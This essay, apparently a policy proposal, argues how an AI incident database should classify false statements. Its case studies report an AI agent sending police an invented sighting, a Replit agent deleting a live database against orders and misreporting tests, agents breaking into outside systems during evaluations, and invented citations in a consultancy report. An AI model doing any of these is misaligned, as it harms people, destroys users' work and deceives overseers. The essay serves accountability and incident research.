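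Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the incident. The model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", and named a street from the page, which contained no description of the perpetrator. It left the name and contact fields empty. Its instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, personal data and destructive submissions, but did not forbid submitting forms.

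| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Form of the falsehood | Invented fact: a sighting that never happened |
| Evidence held | The tip's text, the police website's record, and Anthropic's description of the task and instructions; the full transcript, any reasoning trace and any reruns are missing from the public record |
| Finding about the model | Undetermined |
| Responsible parties | Anthropic, which developed the model and ran the test |
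| Who made each finding | Anthropic and the police on falsity; Anthropic alone on the cause |

Anthropic provisionally believes that Claude "appears to have only been producing example content for the task" and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. The text still counts as an assertion because the police could not have recognised it as an example. If it had stayed in a draft, Anthropic's explanation would be a good reason to exclude it.

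The cause is undetermined, even though software cannot have seen anyone on a street, because a model that fills in a form may produce what people usually write there without drawing on what it represents about itself. The missing description does count against an error from bad input. Anthropic could restore the run to the moment before submission and ask the model whether it had witnessed anything. If the model reliably answered no, the label should change to "knowing falsehood". That label would be compatible with Anthropic's explanation, because a model can represent sample text as false and still send it to someone who will take it as true.

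Nothing in the public accounts supports "purposeful falsehood". The only obvious goal was to complete the task, and an investigator could test whether that was the goal by offering the model an honest way to complete the task, such as a form with a box for test messages. The investigator could also check other submissions. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications. Anthropic's reading would be stronger if the agents had invented details on forms where those details could achieve nothing.

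The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) shows that the police were relaying Anthropic's account of what happened inside the test, so the two are not independent sources for it. The police independently confirmed only that the tip had arrived.

The list of forbidden actions shows that Anthropic had considered the danger of letting a model act on live websites, but not that it knew its models might submit false forms. Evidence of that knowledge would have to come from earlier test results or internal warnings. The coder should therefore record a missing safeguard, but not disregard of a known risk. The entry should also note that Anthropic did not discover the tip until September 28, more than two months later.

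### Replit's coding agent

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. He posted on X that the agent had deleted his live database although he had told it not to change anything. By his account, it then told him that a rollback could not restore the data, but he tried one and it worked. He also said that the agent had hidden faults by inventing data and misreporting tests. He later described a database of about 4,000 fictional people.

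Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and said it should never have been possible. The company began separating its customers' development databases from their live ones. Shaffer Shane and colleagues cite the incident as one that first became public on X and forced an update to the agent.

The deletion was harmful, but it was not a false statement. Each false statement needs its own entry, because the agent could have guessed about the rollback but knowingly misreported the tests. On the public evidence, both entries are undetermined.

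To classify the rollback claim, an investigator would need to know what the agent had been told about Replit's recovery tools. If its instructions stated that rollbacks did not cover databases, the claim was an error from bad input. If they did not cover the subject, a guess is more likely, and the investigator could check that with neutral reruns. If they described the recovery feature correctly, the investigator would need to ask the agent about it from the same point in the conversation. The claim made the damage look worse than it was, so it does not fit a simple theory that all the agent's falsehoods made its work look better.

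The test reports could be more serious. "Knowing falsehood" would be justified if the tool log contained failures before the agent reported success and the agent could describe those failures correctly when asked. The invented people are harder to judge. Programmers routinely fill databases with made-up records for testing, so these records count as a falsehood only if the agent presented them as real. The full conversation should show whether it did.

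Lemkin also posted a message in which the agent said it had panicked. The message should go in the evidence field, but it is weak evidence of the cause because the agent produced this explanation after Lemkin challenged it. Masad's statement also doesn't settle who was responsible for the false reports. He accepted that Replit's safeguards should have prevented the deletion, but separating the databases would not stop an agent from misreporting a test.

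### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system that automates penalties for jobseekers who miss their obligations. After the department published the report in 2025, Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, found that it cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

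The department published a corrected version in October 2025. It included a disclosure that the work had involved a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the department licensed and hosted. Deloitte agreed to refund the final instalment of its fee. It accepted that some references were wrong but did not publicly attribute the errors to the tool. The department said the report's recommendations had not changed.

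The form is easy to classify, because anyone can compare the two versions and search for the missing works. The missing works are invented sources, and the quotation is invented content that the report attributed to a real judgment. The finding about the model must be "undetermined". The tool is a plausible origin because language models often invent references, but a person could have added a reference from another program or garbled a real one.

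To classify the false references as an "unsupported guess", an investigator would need an output from the tool that contained them, the prompt and documents the tool was given, and reruns in which the model gave varying details for the same supposed works. The investigator could use successive drafts to see when each reference first appeared. The department hosted the tool and may hold the prompts and outputs, so the staff of an incident database should ask both the department and Deloitte for them.

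Deloitte's responsibility does not depend on any of this. It delivered a paid report with references that a library search would have exposed as false, which supports a finding of carelessness. To show that Deloitte disregarded a known risk, the coder would need evidence about these specific references, such as a reviewer's ignored warning. General news stories about hallucinations would support only the weaker claim that Deloitte should have checked the references.

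### The cost

A full investigation can require a lot of running time. The comparison in the hypothetical bridge case took 60 short runs, which a chatbot can finish quickly. But each of the agent runs behind the Claude break-ins involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, according to Anthropic, so 60 complete reruns would take between 600 and 2,040 hours. Restarting from just before a false statement avoids most of this work but requires the saved state of the run and access to the same model.

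Searching for unreported incidents can take even more resources. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. It found the four break-ins it already knew about and nothing else as serious. A database couldn't run a comparable search, and the proposal doesn't require one. Coders would record the form, evidence and sources for every confirmed falsehood, and request reruns only for those that caused serious harm or recurred often.

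Most entries would then remain undetermined, but knowing why would still be useful. If 70 out of 100 undetermined entries lacked only a tool log, regulators would have a good argument for requiring companies to keep and disclose tool logs. If most lacked reruns, access to old versions of models would be more valuable.

### Developers' incentive to plead error

A developer would usually prefer readers to believe that its model made an innocent mistake, and the developer often holds the evidence that could show otherwise. In a US misconduct case, the accused researcher wins if the evidence is evenly balanced. A database does not need that rule, because it does not punish anyone. Under the proposal, "error from bad input" and "unsupported guess" also require evidence, so a claim of error without evidence leaves the entry undetermined.

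Developers could still release only the logs that favour them, so the entry should record who selected the evidence. For the break-ins, Anthropic agreed to give METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which makes selective disclosure harder, though METR's initial agreement lasts eight weeks. The entry should also record how much an outside reviewer examined, because a review of a few questions can't confirm a developer's whole account.

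Strict treatment could also discourage companies from disclosing their own incidents. Bot Mutiny reports that after Anthropic disclosed the false police tip and other incidents, Conrad Stosz of Transluce called the voluntary disclosure encouraging but said it underscored the need for independent verification. Recording that a developer reported its own incident would give the developer some credit. Retraction Watch has a code called "Doing the Right Thing" for admirable conduct by someone involved in a retraction. It would be better for an incident database to state plainly that the developer came forward before anyone else noticed, since readers can decide for themselves whether that was admirable.

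### Privacy

Logs may contain medical details, passwords or a company's code. Shaffer Shane and colleagues removed usernames, display names and user IDs from the posts they studied, and used only language models that did not keep the inputs for training. People had chosen to post those exchanges, but a developer's logs contain conversations that users never agreed to share. Someone whose story is distinctive may still be identifiable after their name is deleted.

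The public entry usually needs very little of this material. For a false test report, the entry may need only the number of failures and the agent's final sentence, not the code. In the Philadelphia case, it can omit the victim's name and the street. A reviewer bound by confidentiality can read the rest and state whether the summary is accurate. If privacy prevents even that, the record should list the item as missing and the finding as undetermined.

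Organisations affected by an incident may also want secrecy. Anthropic says in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that it left out names and some details because the organisations asked it to and because details could expose vulnerabilities in their systems. These are legitimate reasons for a redaction, and the entry should state them so that readers don't assume the developer is protecting itself.

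### Recording only the output and the harm

A simpler database would record what the model produced and what harm followed, but not the cause. Coders could agree more easily, and nobody would have to decide what a model represented as true. People harmed by a false statement may also care little whether it was a guess. The OECD and the EU already define incidents by harm.

Keeping the cause out of a record is difficult. The OECD monitor's entry on the Claude break-ins lists misconfiguration as the cause, although the monitor has no field for what a model represented as true. Without such a field, someone can put a cause in the summary without meeting a standard of proof or making clear who proposed it.

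The cause can also change the remedy. If misconfiguration fully explained the break-ins, companies could prevent similar ones by isolating their test environments. Anthropic's experiments suggest that isolation would leave a problem in the model, since Mythos 5 kept taking offensive actions even when changes to the transcript made it clearer that the target was real. The harm an incident caused can be a poor guide to whether it deserves investigation. The false murder tip did little damage because the website marked it as spam, but the same behaviour on another site could have led detectives to investigate an innocent person.

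A database with too few staff to assess causes could still use the fields for form, evidence and sources, and mark the finding about the model "not assessed". Researchers who later obtained the logs could then complete the entry without first removing a coder's guess based on a headline.
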